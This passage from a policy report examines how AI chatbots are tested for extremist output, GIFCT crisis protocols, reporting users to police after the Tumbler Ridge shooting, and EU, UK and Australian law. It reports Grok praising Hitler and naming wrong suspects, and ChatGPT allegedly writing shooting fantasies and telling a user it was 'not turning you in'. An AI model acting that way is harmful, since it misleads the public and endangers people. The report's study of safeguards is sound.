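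| ADL index | ADL researchers | The model recognises and counters harmful ideas |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN | Researchers posing as teenagers | The model does not help plan an attack |

A shared test would need an agreed set of requests and grading rules, but not an agreed definition of terrorism. Testers could label each request by type, such as a recruitment speech, praise for an attack or an analysis of propaganda, and report how often models complied with each type. Companies that disagreed about whether to allow analysis of propaganda could still compare how often their models wrote recruitment speeches. Testers would have to keep some requests secret so that developers could not train on them, and let independent researchers check the grading.

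Language coverage is another gap. Anthropic tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. This is a reasonable spread, but it omits Somali, Urdu, Pashto and Turkish, which are relevant to several listed groups. Anthropic also publishes one combined rate, so good results in the other six languages could hide a weakness in Arabic. Adding languages to a shared test would require native speakers who know the extremist vocabulary, because a prompt translated from English may not resemble what a recruiter would write.

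### Models that anyone can download

Users can often undo a downloadable model's safety training, so a score for the released version shows how the model behaves by default, but not the most harmful text it could write after someone modifies it.

Default behaviour still matters, because many people use downloadable models unchanged and companies build products on them. In December 2025 the ADL published a test of 17 downloadable models with prompts about antisemitism and dangerous activities. The results varied widely, and Microsoft's Phi-4 did much better than Google's Gemma 3. Such a comparison could help a small company choose a model for a chat service.

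The quality of a model's writing matters more than its refusal rate to a propagandist who is willing to alter the model. Testers could measure writing quality by asking specialists to judge text from a version without safety training. Anthropic already tests such versions of its own models internally for some risks. If an altered downloadable model wrote recruitment material about as well as the best hosted models, stricter refusals by hosted services would mainly stop people who lacked the time or skill to switch to it.

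### Grok's praise of Hitler

In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". When a user asked which twentieth-century figure would best deal with a post that appeared to celebrate the deaths of children in the Texas floods, Grok named Hitler. Some users were trying to provoke it, but many of the requests were ordinary questions on a public thread.

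xAI deleted posts and apologised. It blamed a change to code outside the underlying language model, which had been active for 16 hours. The change had brought back old instructions telling Grok not to fear offending people who were politically correct, and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to echo extremist views in users' posts.

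xAI changed Grok's instructions in a way that made the chatbot likely to praise Hitler, and did not catch the problem before the public did. Nothing suggests that the company intended this result. Testing the model alone would probably have missed the problem, since it depended on both the new instructions and the hostile threads in Grok's input. The instructions made Grok less safe, whereas the claude.ai system prompt makes Claude safer. Providers therefore need to repeat their extremism tests when they change a system prompt, using realistic threads as input, as well as when they release a model.

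The incident also differed from a private chat because Grok's answers were immediately public as posts on X, which users could share without copying text from another service. A bot that posts automatically needs a stricter standard than a private chatbot because millions of people can see a single bad answer.

### Whether generated propaganda persuades people

All these tests measure what a model writes or helps with, and none measures how the text affects readers. A recruitment speech counts as one failure whether it is clumsy or excellent.

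In an experiment published in 2024, Stephane Baele and colleagues showed extremist texts to academic experts, who often could not tell the AI-generated ones from the real ones. This is some evidence that generated text can pass as genuine, but not that readers find it persuasive.

In the best-known experiment on persuasion, published in 2024, Josh Goldstein and colleagues gave American adults either real state propaganda from covert foreign campaigns or articles that GPT-3 had written to make the same points. Among people who read no article, 24.4 percent agreed with the propaganda's main claims, compared with 43.5 percent of those who read GPT-3's version and 47.4 percent of those who read the original. GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive as the originals, and current models write much better.

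Agreeing with a claim about foreign policy is still very different from joining an armed group. The experiment measured opinions right after reading, and participants didn't have to give up anything or take a risk. Recruitment usually takes repeated contact and often involves a friend or an online community. A pamphlet might contribute to that process without changing many minds by itself.

A chatbot can answer objections and adapt to the person it is talking to, which may make it more persuasive than a pamphlet. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns. The model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

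Researchers cannot ethically try to recruit volunteers into a terrorist group, and even a large experiment would probably be too small to detect an effect on violence. They can study whether models persuade people away from extremism. In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello and colleagues had people who believed conspiracy theories discuss them with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Conspiracy theories differ from violent extremism, but the result suggests that a conversation with a model can change firmly held beliefs. A provider could run a similar trial that compares chatbot arguments against violence with a neutral control conversation, and measure whether the chatbot's answers make people more or less sympathetic to political violence.

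## Crisis protocols during and after attacks

Tests run before a model's release cannot include the footage and manifesto of an attack that has not happened yet. Once an attacker films a killing, companies need to learn that the film exists, agree on what it shows and warn each other before copies spread. They do this through crisis protocols, which are agreed procedures for sharing information among companies and governments during and after an attack. The best documented of these protocols is GIFCT's.

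### From first report to closure

GIFCT passes messages between its members when a violent event might have an online component. GIFCT and its members alerted each other to 113 incidents in 2025, but GIFCT formally activated its Incident Response Framework only 14 times.

GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026), a notice about an attack in Kuching, Malaysia, shows what an activation involves. Members were already discussing the attack when GIFCT activated the framework at 8:46 a.m. US Eastern time on 21 October. The Operating Board, made up of member companies, must approve any activation that concerns material made by the attacker. After the activation, GIFCT alerted all its members, the Malaysian government and its own Independent Advisory Committee. Members could add hashes of the attacker's videos and images to the shared database. Meanwhile, each company searched its own service and applied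 its own rules to what it found.

GIFCT closed the activation about 31 hours later, after considering how long ago the violence had ended and how often people were still trying to upload new versions. By then members had added about 826 items. After an activation, GIFCT sends members an intelligence bulletin and, if the attacker made content, holds debriefs with governments and civil society groups.

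### From one protocol to three types

The procedure that GIFCT wrote after the Christchurch attack was the Content Incident Protocol. According to GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol*, an event had to meet four conditions:

- It was a terrorist, violent extremist or mass violence event.
- The attacker or an accomplice had livestreamed or recorded video.
- The video showed murder or attempted murder.
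- The video was on members' platforms, or so widespread that it would inevitably reach them.

GIFCT first activated the protocol in October 2019, after a shooting in Halle, Germany. It later added a Content Incident level, which also covered an attacker's photos, audio and text, and a more general Incident level.

In September 2025, GIFCT replaced these levels with three types that it does not rank by seriousness. GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* defines them as follows:

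- A Perpetrator Content Incident concerns content that the attacker made and that relates directly to the attack.
- A Digital Footprint Incident concerns an attacker who was very active online but made no media as part of the attack.
- An Incident Advisory concerns an event about which the facts are very unclear, or which has no obvious end in the short term.

GIFCT can move an advisory to another type as it learns more. The old protocol had no dedicated category for attacks in which the useful evidence is an account history or a set of contacts, and the revised protocol accommodates them.

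### What the public log shows

GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists every activation since 2019. There were 5 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 28 in 2026 by 10 November. Of all these, 36 fall under the new types.

| Type | 2025 | 2026, to 10 November | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident Advisory | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Perpetrator Content Incident | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Digital Footprint Incident | 1 | 7 | 8 |

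Attackers made media in 31 to 78 percent of the logged cases, depending on how many of the 17 advisories concern attacks that the attacker filmed. Only the eight Digital Footprint Incidents exclude attacker-made media by definition, so the log does not show that two thirds of attacks now leave nothing to hash. The mix of cases also changes quickly, as 6 of the 11 Perpetrator Content Incidents date from the five and a half weeks between 14 September and 21 October 2026.

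GIFCT members often find little to hash, even when an attacker makes content. The following figures come from GIFCT's notices on nine of the 11 cases.

| Attack | Date | Hours active | Items added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow Oblast, Russia | December 2025 | 32 | 6,681 |
| Trescore Balneario, Italy | March 2026 | 32 | 45 |
| San Diego, United States | May 2026 | 46 | 110 |
| Montreal, Canada | June 2026 | 34 | 6 |
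| Schongau, Germany | July 2026 | 23 | 4 |
| Banga, Philippines | September 2026 | 72 | 3 |
| Rome, Italy | September 2026 | 23 | 42 |
| Umhlali, South Africa | October 2026 | 26 | 4 |
| Kuching, Malaysia | October 2026 | 31 | 826 |

The median is 42 items. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2025) calls the 6,681 items from Moscow Oblast "visually distinct", but at the end of the year the database held almost the same number of hashes (6,652) labeled with that attack. The notices therefore probably count hashes, and one video can have many hashes. A low count could mean that members contained the footage early, or that few people wanted to share it.

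File-matching tools are still useful in a minority of attacks, and those attacks occasionally involve a great deal of material. The tools are less useful for text. The San Diego attackers left a manifesto, but GIFCT (2026) mentions only video and image hashes in its notice about the attack.

### The EU and Christchurch Call protocols

The European Union's voluntary Crisis Protocol, which EU ministers endorsed in October 2019, gives police a larger role. It covers content that comes from a recent or continuing attack, shows harm to people or calls for imminent harm, and seems likely to spread rapidly across several services. National authorities and companies can raise the alarm, and Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinates the exchange of links, files and other information between them. When the crisis ends, the participants review what they did.

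The Christchurch Call announced its own shared protocol in September 2019. It lets the governments and companies that support the Call warn each other, compare information while content is spreading and hold a review afterwards. GIFCT's *Handbook on Measuring and Evaluating Incident Response Online* (2023) notes that Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also have national protocols, so a large company may receive several alerts about one attack.

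The organisers have tried to make these procedures work together. GIFCT tested its protocol alongside the EU's at Europol's headquarters in September 2019, and Counter Terror Business describes a later exercise that also included the Christchurch Call.

The EU's definition suits AI-generated material better than GIFCT's does. If someone used a model to write a call for copycat attacks and it spread after a real attack, the EU protocol could cover it, while GIFCT's Perpetrator Content Incident would cover it only if the attacker or an accomplice had made it. But the EU protocol depends on content spreading between services, and a chatbot's private answer does not spread until the user posts it.

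### Pirkkala and Palm Springs

On 20 May 2025, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland. He filmed the attack and had emailed a manifesto to a newspaper just beforehand. Baumgartner (2025) writes in *AI at the Centre* that the boy reportedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack, and that OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged this by July.

GIFCT activated the Content Incident Protocol, then its highest response level, at 5:13 p.m. Finnish time, several hours after the stabbings. It notified the Finnish government, Europol and the EU Internet Forum, which brings together governments and technology companies, according to its *Incident Response* (2025). Both the manifesto and the footage qualified for the database, but all 53 hashes that members added before GIFCT closed the activation the next day were of video.

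Three days before the Pirkkala attack, a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. The FBI later said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. GIFCT logged this attack under the more general Incident level.

GIFCT's response to Pirkkala was stronger because the attacker had made a video that was spreading. GIFCT's criteria did not include the reported use of AI. In both cases, the best evidence of that use would be in the attacker's conversations with the chatbot. Removing copies of a video does not preserve those conversations or show how the chatbot responded.

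### What an activation could ask of a model provider

GIFCT's framework does not require members to take any particular action after an alert. At the end of 2025, GIFCT counted five members that provide AI services, and it has not published separate duties for them. OpenAI, which does not appear to be a member, would need to learn about an attack some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic support the Christchurch Call, whose supporters promise to develop a rapid and coordinated response to attacks, but the Call does not specify what a chatbot should do. No major provider appears to have published a procedure for the hours after an attack.

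The measures in the middle column below are therefore proposals, based on what each type of activation is for.

| Type | What a provider could do | What exists already |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator Content Incident | Check uploads for the footage and manifesto, and refuse to make new versions | A shared hash database, and providers' general rules against promoting extremism |
| Digital Footprint Incident | Find the attacker's accounts and stop automatic deletion of their records | A GIFCT goal of sharing more threat indicators with AI companies |
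| Incident Advisory | Mark claims as unconfirmed, and avoid naming or depicting suspects without good evidence | Providers' general efforts to make answers accurate |

Blocking known footage is the easiest measure to set up, because a provider connected to the shared hash database could check uploads against a new hash as soon as another member added it. But Anthropic does not appear to be connected, and eSafety found that Google was not checking Gemini uploads this way in early 2024. After a match, the model could still help a reporter work out where the video was filmed, but refuse to edit it into a highlight reel.

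A new manifesto needs a stricter rule than an old one because a full translation in the first days after an attack could bring it to new readers when interest is highest. OpenAI's published rules let a model translate text that the user supplies. A provider could temporarily offer summaries instead, with exceptions for newsrooms and investigators it has vetted. The provider would need a copy of the manifesto to recognise it, and GIFCT's *News* mentions READ, a restricted-access library of extremist documents, which is a possible source.

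To stop people generating fake footage, a provider could temporarily refuse requests for realistic pictures or video of the attack. It should still allow requests for memorial posters or maps of road closures. The restriction would have no effect on models that people run on their own computers.

When GIFCT activates a Digital Footprint Incident, a provider's most urgent task would be to preserve records. Investigators may never recover an attacker's conversations if the provider deletes them, while an uninvolved person's conversations can be kept briefly and deleted later. This is a good reason to suspend deletion on fairly weak evidence, as long as the provider restricts who can read the records and requires much stronger evidence before giving them to anyone.

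GIFCT's working group on AI lists as a near-term goal a knowledge hub for members, with threat indicators and data tagged according to the incident framework. The group does not propose a rule on keeping conversations. Baumgartner suggests limiting how often users can make sensitive queries and keeping an audit trail for investigations. An audit trail would help after an attack like the one in Palm Springs, but the provider would have to keep records on many users who never planned an attack.

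### False answers in the first hours

Chatbots are least reliable just after an attack. Their training data contains nothing about the event, so they have to rely on web searches or posts, and the earliest posts are often wrong. Without a search, a chatbot may treat a real attack as fictional.

Both problems appeared after a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk in Orem, Utah, in September 2025, an event that GIFCT lists as an Incident Advisory. CBS News found ten posts in which Grok named the wrong person as the suspect, and more than a dozen in which it said Kirk was alive the day after his death. A bot from the search company Perplexity called the shooting hypothetical. Google's AI search summary wrongly said the FBI was looking for a man who had asked Kirk a question.

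Users also asked Grok to sharpen the FBI's blurry photographs of the suspect. An image generator cannot recover details the camera did not record, so it invents plausible ones. A sheriff's office in Utah reposted one of these pictures before warning that AI appeared to have altered it. Providers could prevent this by refusing to "enhance" photographs of unidentified suspects while police are searching for them.

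Grok made similar mistakes in December 2025, after two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney. TechCrunch reported that Grok credited Edward Crabtree with disarming one of the attackers. Ahmed al Ahmed had actually done so, and Grok misidentified him in another post as an Israeli hostage. Grok later corrected some of its answers. GIFCT issued an advisory for this attack too, but X, where Grok posts its replies, left GIFCT during 2025.

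These are documented examples, not error rates. Grok's mistakes are also easier to find than mistakes in private chats because Grok answers in public.

When an advisory is issued, a provider could switch to stricter rules for questions about the event. The chatbot would name a suspect only if police or a court had done so, give the time of its latest source, and say what nobody has confirmed. Official sources can also be wrong. On the evening of Kirk's death, the FBI's director announced that a subject was in custody, then said less than two hours later that the agency had released the subject. A chatbot that had repeated the first announcement with its source and time would have misled users less than one that said police had caught the killer.

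### Fake and restyled attack media

When GIFCT reviewed its framework before the 2025 update, participants had "widespread concerns" about a possible rise in AI-generated content around attacks, according to GIFCT's summary. Someone could fake footage of an attack, or turn real footage into a cartoon or game scene that no longer matches the original's hash.

There is little public evidence that this has happened at scale. Most of GIFCT's notices list few items, which suggests that generated variants were not widespread on members' services, although the counts exclude any variants that members failed to detect. The Christchurch video produced far more hashes than the thousands from Moscow Oblast, and did so before modern generators existed, so the Moscow Oblast total is not evidence of AI use. GIFCT could help by reporting how many items appear to be AI-generated.

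The best-known AI-generated images after recent attacks have been false evidence rather than propaganda. After the Bondi attack, for instance, AFP reported on a fake picture that appeared to show a wounded survivor having stage blood applied. Such a picture can be cruel to a victim and mislead millions of people, but it does not qualify as a Perpetrator Content Incident because the attackers did not make it.

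People also restyle attacks without AI. *The Virtual Recreation of Extremist Violence on TikTok* (2026), by the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism (GPAHE), describes users recreating white supremacist attacks in the virtual reality game BONELAB, down to the weapons, locations and neo-Nazi symbols. GPAHE found the videos circulating in the True Crime Community. TikTok removed 37 videos and seven accounts after further reports, according to GPAHE's *Following Intervention, TikTok Removes 37 Videos Linked to White Supremacist Attacks* (2026). These figures depend on what campaigners reported, so they don't measure how common the videos are. But they show that this material has an audience, and a video generator would let people make it without building the scene in a game.

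Recreations of an attack can appear years later, long after any crisis protocol activation has ended. Providers therefore have to refuse them under their permanent rules, with the crisis protocol adding only the details of the newest attack.

### Speed, error and outside oversight

Delay is harmful because footage spreads within minutes. Twitch stopped the livestream of a racist attack in Buffalo, New York, within two minutes, but copies spread to other services (Kramer, 2022, *The terrorism database big platforms rely on*). GIFCT activated its protocol more than two hours after the shooting began.

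GIFCT's 2023 handbook nevertheless puts accuracy ahead of speed in communications about an incident. For a model provider, the right balance between the two depends on the measure. Pausing the restyling of a video by mistake does users little harm, so a provider could start the pause as soon as the first awareness message arrived. Naming a suspect can put an innocent person in danger, so a chatbot should wait before doing so. Temporary rules should also expire unless someone renews them. Seven of the nine activations in the table closed within 36 hours, which suggests that a two-day limit would often be long enough for measures against footage.

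Outsiders cannot easily judge how quickly or accurately GIFCT responds. It publishes the time of an activation but does not routinely give the time of the attack. The dates in the log don't reliably show when an attack happened, since the San Diego entry is dated a day before the activation and the Palm Springs entry is dated a day after the bombing. The notices also omit how many posts companies removed, how many of those were news reports, and how many hashes were wrong.

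GIFCT (2025) said the new framework would increase transparency, but its notices now explain less about why it acted. The Pirkkala notice listed the criteria the attack met, including that the footage showed attempted murder and was on several members' platforms. Notices under the new framework say only that content made by the perpetrator of a violent extremist attack was circulating.

The companies on the Operating Board decide whether to activate a Perpetrator Content Incident, and GIFCT tells its advisory committee afterwards. The committee has raised concerns about GIFCT's governance. GIFCT's *Response to IAC Annual Report* defends the structure as a way to stay focused on its mission and notes that the committee's chair attends Board meetings. In November 2026, GIFCT announced a new Independent Advisory Council and said it wanted outside advice to be more flexible and better integrated.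 GIFCT is also adding an elected seat to the Board, but the seat is for another member company. It would do more to reveal mistakes if independent reviewers examined a sample of hashes and enforcement decisions after each activation, and this would not slow the initial response.

Outside checks would matter more if GIFCT extended the framework to chatbot conversations. GIFCT routinely alerts the government of the country where an attack took place, so it alerted Russia after the Moscow Oblast attack. In its notice, GIFCT reported only that it had told the government about the activation. If members were also known to preserve an attacker's chats, an alert could prompt a government to demand them, along with the chats of anyone it described as an accomplice.

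## Account bans, police referrals and legal duties

A platform that finds a recruitment video can delete it. When a chatbot refuses to write a recruitment speech, there is nothing to delete, but the refusal doesn't change why the user wanted the speech. The provider therefore has to decide whether to ban the user, report them to the police or take no action, and the conversation may show whether they were writing a thesis or planning an attack.

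Often the provider takes no further action. Anthropic reserves the right to warn users and to slow, limit, suspend or end their access. A warning helps honest users understand what went wrong, but it also gives dishonest users a rough idea of what triggers monitoring. A banned user can open another account or switch to a downloadable model, and the provider can then no longer monitor someone it thought dangerous. It could warn other companies, as members of Lantern do about child abusers. Only a report to the police is likely to stop an attack, but it is also the hardest step to undo if the provider has misread the conversation.

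OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company chooses between these steps. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff read them in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or, in a small number of serious cases, pass the case on for a fuller investigation. In June 2025, OpenAI's reviewers considered telling the police about a Canadian user but decided a ban was enough.

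### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself. OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press article *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed what she had written about gun violence. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

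In its letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" and that the case therefore fell below its threshold for a referral. British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI was also cautious about referrals in general because, it told The Globe and Mail, too many could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a campaign page by the law firm Edelson.

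The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted its investigators after the shooting, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI also found her second account and gave it to the police.

In its letter to Solomon, OpenAI promised a direct contact point for Canadian police and said that mental health and behavioural experts now helped it assess difficult cases. Most importantly, it said it no longer expected a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before it would make a referral. OpenAI said the new criteria would have led it to report the account it banned in June.

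The company had begun revising its criteria "several months" before the letter, and so probably before the attack. The letter does not mention any review of earlier bans under the new criteria. Such a review might have led OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar while she was still alive. It would also take fairly little work, because staff have already read the worst conversations. Any provider that lowers its threshold should recheck its recent bans.

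Canadian ministers were dissatisfied. Solomon wanted companies to escalate credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation, BetaKit reported in *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Solomon also asked OpenAI to let the Canadian AI Safety Institute assess its new procedures, according to *OpenAI faces pressure after Canadian shooting, pledges safety overhaul* (2026). Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

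The dispute then moved to the American courts. In September, 30 new plaintiffs brought the number of claims against OpenAI and Altman to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September, seeking money for a replacement school, mental health care and other costs, along with a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

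On 3 December, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of that history released, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited the continuing police investigation and provincial privacy law as reasons for secrecy, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for it. Corley withheld the conversations about weapons and explosives while the parties work out how to file them under seal.

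An amended complaint filed on 8 December alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly wrote stories, at the attacker's request, in which she carried out shootings, including one at a mall (The Canadian Press, *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter, lawsuit alleges*, 2026). When she said that she also planned to attack the West Edmonton Mall, the chatbot allegedly told her that it was "not turning you in". OpenAI accepts that her messages involved violent content but accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says that in the full conversation, ChatGPT refused to engage with her dangerous talk and urged her to get help at once.

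Few of the rules that platforms use for terrorist content would have caught these stories. As described, the stories name no group and do not urge anyone to act, so a moderator could easily classify them as fiction. The warning sign is that the user kept casting herself as the killer. A stated plan to attack a real mall is much stronger evidence. If she sent that message from the account that OpenAI reviewed in June, the decision not to call the police is hard to defend. If she sent it from the second account, the main failure was that OpenAI did not notice that a banned user had returned.

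### Published thresholds

In August 2025, OpenAI said it "may refer" a case to the police if human reviewers found an imminent danger to others, according to heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*. By April 2026, OpenAI was using firmer wording, saying "we notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

Anthropic commits itself to less, since its usage policy promises reports to the authorities only about child sexual abuse and exploitation. If a government asks for a user's data, Anthropic requires a valid legal demand such as a warrant, except in emergencies that could cause imminent physical harm or death. Anthropic changed its consumer privacy policy in July 2026. According to *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a critical post on the forum LessWrong, the company may now share conversations with the police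 or other third parties if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the change as "added clarity" and says it does not apply to business customers.

| Company | Published standard | What the company says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Imminent danger to others | May refer the case to police |
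| OpenAI, April 2026 | Imminent and credible risk, even without a stated target, means or timing | Notifies police |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Good-faith belief that disclosure is needed to prevent serious harm | May disclose |
| Meta | To prevent death or imminent bodily harm | May disclose |

Meta's standard, like Anthropic's, comes from a general privacy policy. ConductAtlas lists it among similar clauses from other companies. These clauses allow a company to disclose data but don't specify when it will. Anthropic may have a precise internal threshold, but users cannot find out what it is.

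The word "imminent" in OpenAI's rule is a problem because Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban, and few people would call an attack eight months away imminent. The more flexible criteria help with users who leave out the details of a plan, but less with those who are still far from acting. Such users may need a response from someone other than the police. OpenAI already notifies parents in rare cases when a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress, and in April it was about to let adults name a trusted contact. Both features were designed for users in distress, so OpenAI would have to decide whether a threat to other people should also trigger them.

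### Missed warnings and false alarms

OpenAI has been criticized both for reporting users to the police and for failing to report one. In 2025, it disclosed that it scanned conversations and sometimes contacted the police. *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* (Al-Sibai) describes the anger of many users. Six months later, ministers demanded to know why the company had not reported a user to the RCMP.

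*Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, opposes a legal duty to report. It argues that a company that could be punished for not reporting would report anything doubtful, and the police would have to investigate large numbers of ambiguous conversations. CIGI also notes that the police in Tumbler Ridge already knew about the attacker's mental health crises and the guns in her home, whereas OpenAI had only her chats.

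That last fact also supports reporting. The police had most of the context but did not know what she was writing to ChatGPT, and a referral in June 2025 would have told them. They might still have lacked legal grounds to act, but they would have had a reason to look at her case again.

CIGI's concern about volume is well founded. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for all kinds of violations. Reporting one in a thousand of them to the police would have meant about 63 reports a day from one company. Most flags for rare violations are false, so if a provider reported people without careful human review, police would visit the homes of many novelists and students. Such visits can be dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis.

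Monitoring also affects people whom nobody reports. Someone with violent thoughts may tell a chatbot because they are afraid to tell anyone else, and the chatbot may persuade them to see a doctor. If they expect to be reported to the police, they may say nothing. There is no good public estimate of how many people this deters. Therapists face a similar tension. In California, they have had a duty since *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976) to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask more questions before deciding what to do.

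A narrow duty to report users to the police seems better than either a broad duty or leaving the decision entirely to companies. It could apply only after a trained reviewer had concluded that a user posed a credible threat to life, and it could protect companies that made a reasonable judgement in good faith. Police forces would need a specialist unit to receive the reports, and should tell companies which reports were useful. Without that feedback, a company cannot know whether its threshold for reporting is too high or too low.

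### European Union rules

The EU's terrorist content regulation lets a national authority order a hosting service to remove terrorist content, or block access to it across the EU, within one hour. The regulation applies to services that store information at a user's request, but only insofar as they make that information available to a potentially unlimited number of people.

A private chat does not meet this condition, so an authority cannot use a removal order against an ISIS-style speech that only the requester can see. Several chatbots also let a user share a conversation as a web page, which probably does meet the condition because anyone with the address can open it. The provider then publishes the speech much as any web host would. The provider could object that the model supplied the words, but an authority would have a good reply, since the user asked for the speech and chose to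 publish it.

Public bots are harder to classify. If someone builds a bot that plays an ISIS recruiter on a role-play service, a removal order could cover its name, description and opening message because everybody can see them. It is less clear whether an order could cover the bot's later answers, since each goes to one person. Grok's replies on X are a simpler case because they are public posts on a hosting service.

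A provider could easily disable a shared page within an hour, but the order would not stop the model from writing the speech again for the next user who asked.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers a wider range of services, and its rule on reporting crimes may matter more for chatbots than removal orders do. Article 18 requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it learns of information suggesting that someone has committed, or is likely to commit, a crime that threatens a person's life or safety. This applies even if the threat is not imminent and the information is not public. If a chatbot that stores conversations counts as a hosting service, OpenAI and Anthropic already have a legal duty to report in the EU, and the threshold for reporting is lower than the one OpenAI sets for itself.

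It is unsettled whether ChatGPT counts as a hosting service, the category covered by Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act. In August 2026, the European Commission designated it as a very large online search engine after OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU (PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026)). Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued for this classification on the grounds that the law should look at what a service does, even if it writes answers instead of listing links. Article 18 does not apply to search engines as such, but storing a user's chats is a separate function from searching the web, and a court could treat that part of ChatGPT as hosting.

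The designation requires OpenAI to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content, and to pay for independent audits. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* gives January 2027 as the compliance deadline, while PPC Land gives the end of December. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* counts users of ChatGPT's search features, so a recruitment speech that the model writes without searching may fall outside the assessment. Anthropic puts its EU user numbers well below the 45 million threshold, so it does not have these extra duties.

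The EU's AI Act barely addresses terrorist content. It bans systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, which could cover a chatbot built to radicalise users. Developers of the most capable models must also manage systemic risks. The accompanying code of practice requires all of them to consider four: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Propaganda fits only under harmful manipulation, and only in serious cases.

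### Britain and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act regulates search services and services on which users encounter each other's content. Ofcom, the regulator, has said in guidance since 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that search several websites, and services that let users share generated content or create chatbots for others. These services have to assess and reduce the risk of terrorist content. A chatbot that only talks to one user at a time, doesn't search the web and cannot produce pornography falls outside the Act. The Act therefore applies more clearly to Character.AI, where users create chatbots for others, than to a plain writing assistant, although both could write the same speech.

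In February 2026, the British government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers. Applying them to private answers would raise a new difficulty, because a generated speech that only the requester has seen may not be illegal content until somebody publishes it.

Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, has concentrated on the people who make extremist chatbots. After a bot posing as an ISIS leader tried to recruit him, he called for laws that could apply to the companies behind such systems. In a 2025 report he suggested an offence of creating or possessing a computer program designed to stir up racial or religious hatred. Prosecutors would only have to prove what the program's maker intended, so they could avoid the question of who "said" what the bot wrote. The offence would rarely apply to a general-purpose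 chatbot that somebody had misused.

Section 38B of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 also requires anyone with information that they know or believe might help prevent an act of terrorism to disclose it, unless they have a reasonable excuse. Failing to do so is an offence. This duty could apply to a human reviewer at an AI company. It covers only terrorism, so it might not require the reviewer to report a user planning a school shooting with no political, religious, racial or ideological aim.

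Australia comes closest to regulating generation itself. An industry standard in force since December 2024 covers some generative AI services and websites that distribute models, and its strictest rules concern child abuse and "pro-terror" material. The standard applies whether or not anyone publishes the output. The regulator, eSafety, can also issue notices that compel companies to explain their safeguards, as it did with Google. In October 2025, it sent similar notices to four companies that offer AI companions, this time about protecting children. A notice produces information that outsiders would not otherwise get, but it does not oblige a company to adopt a particular safeguard.

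### American law

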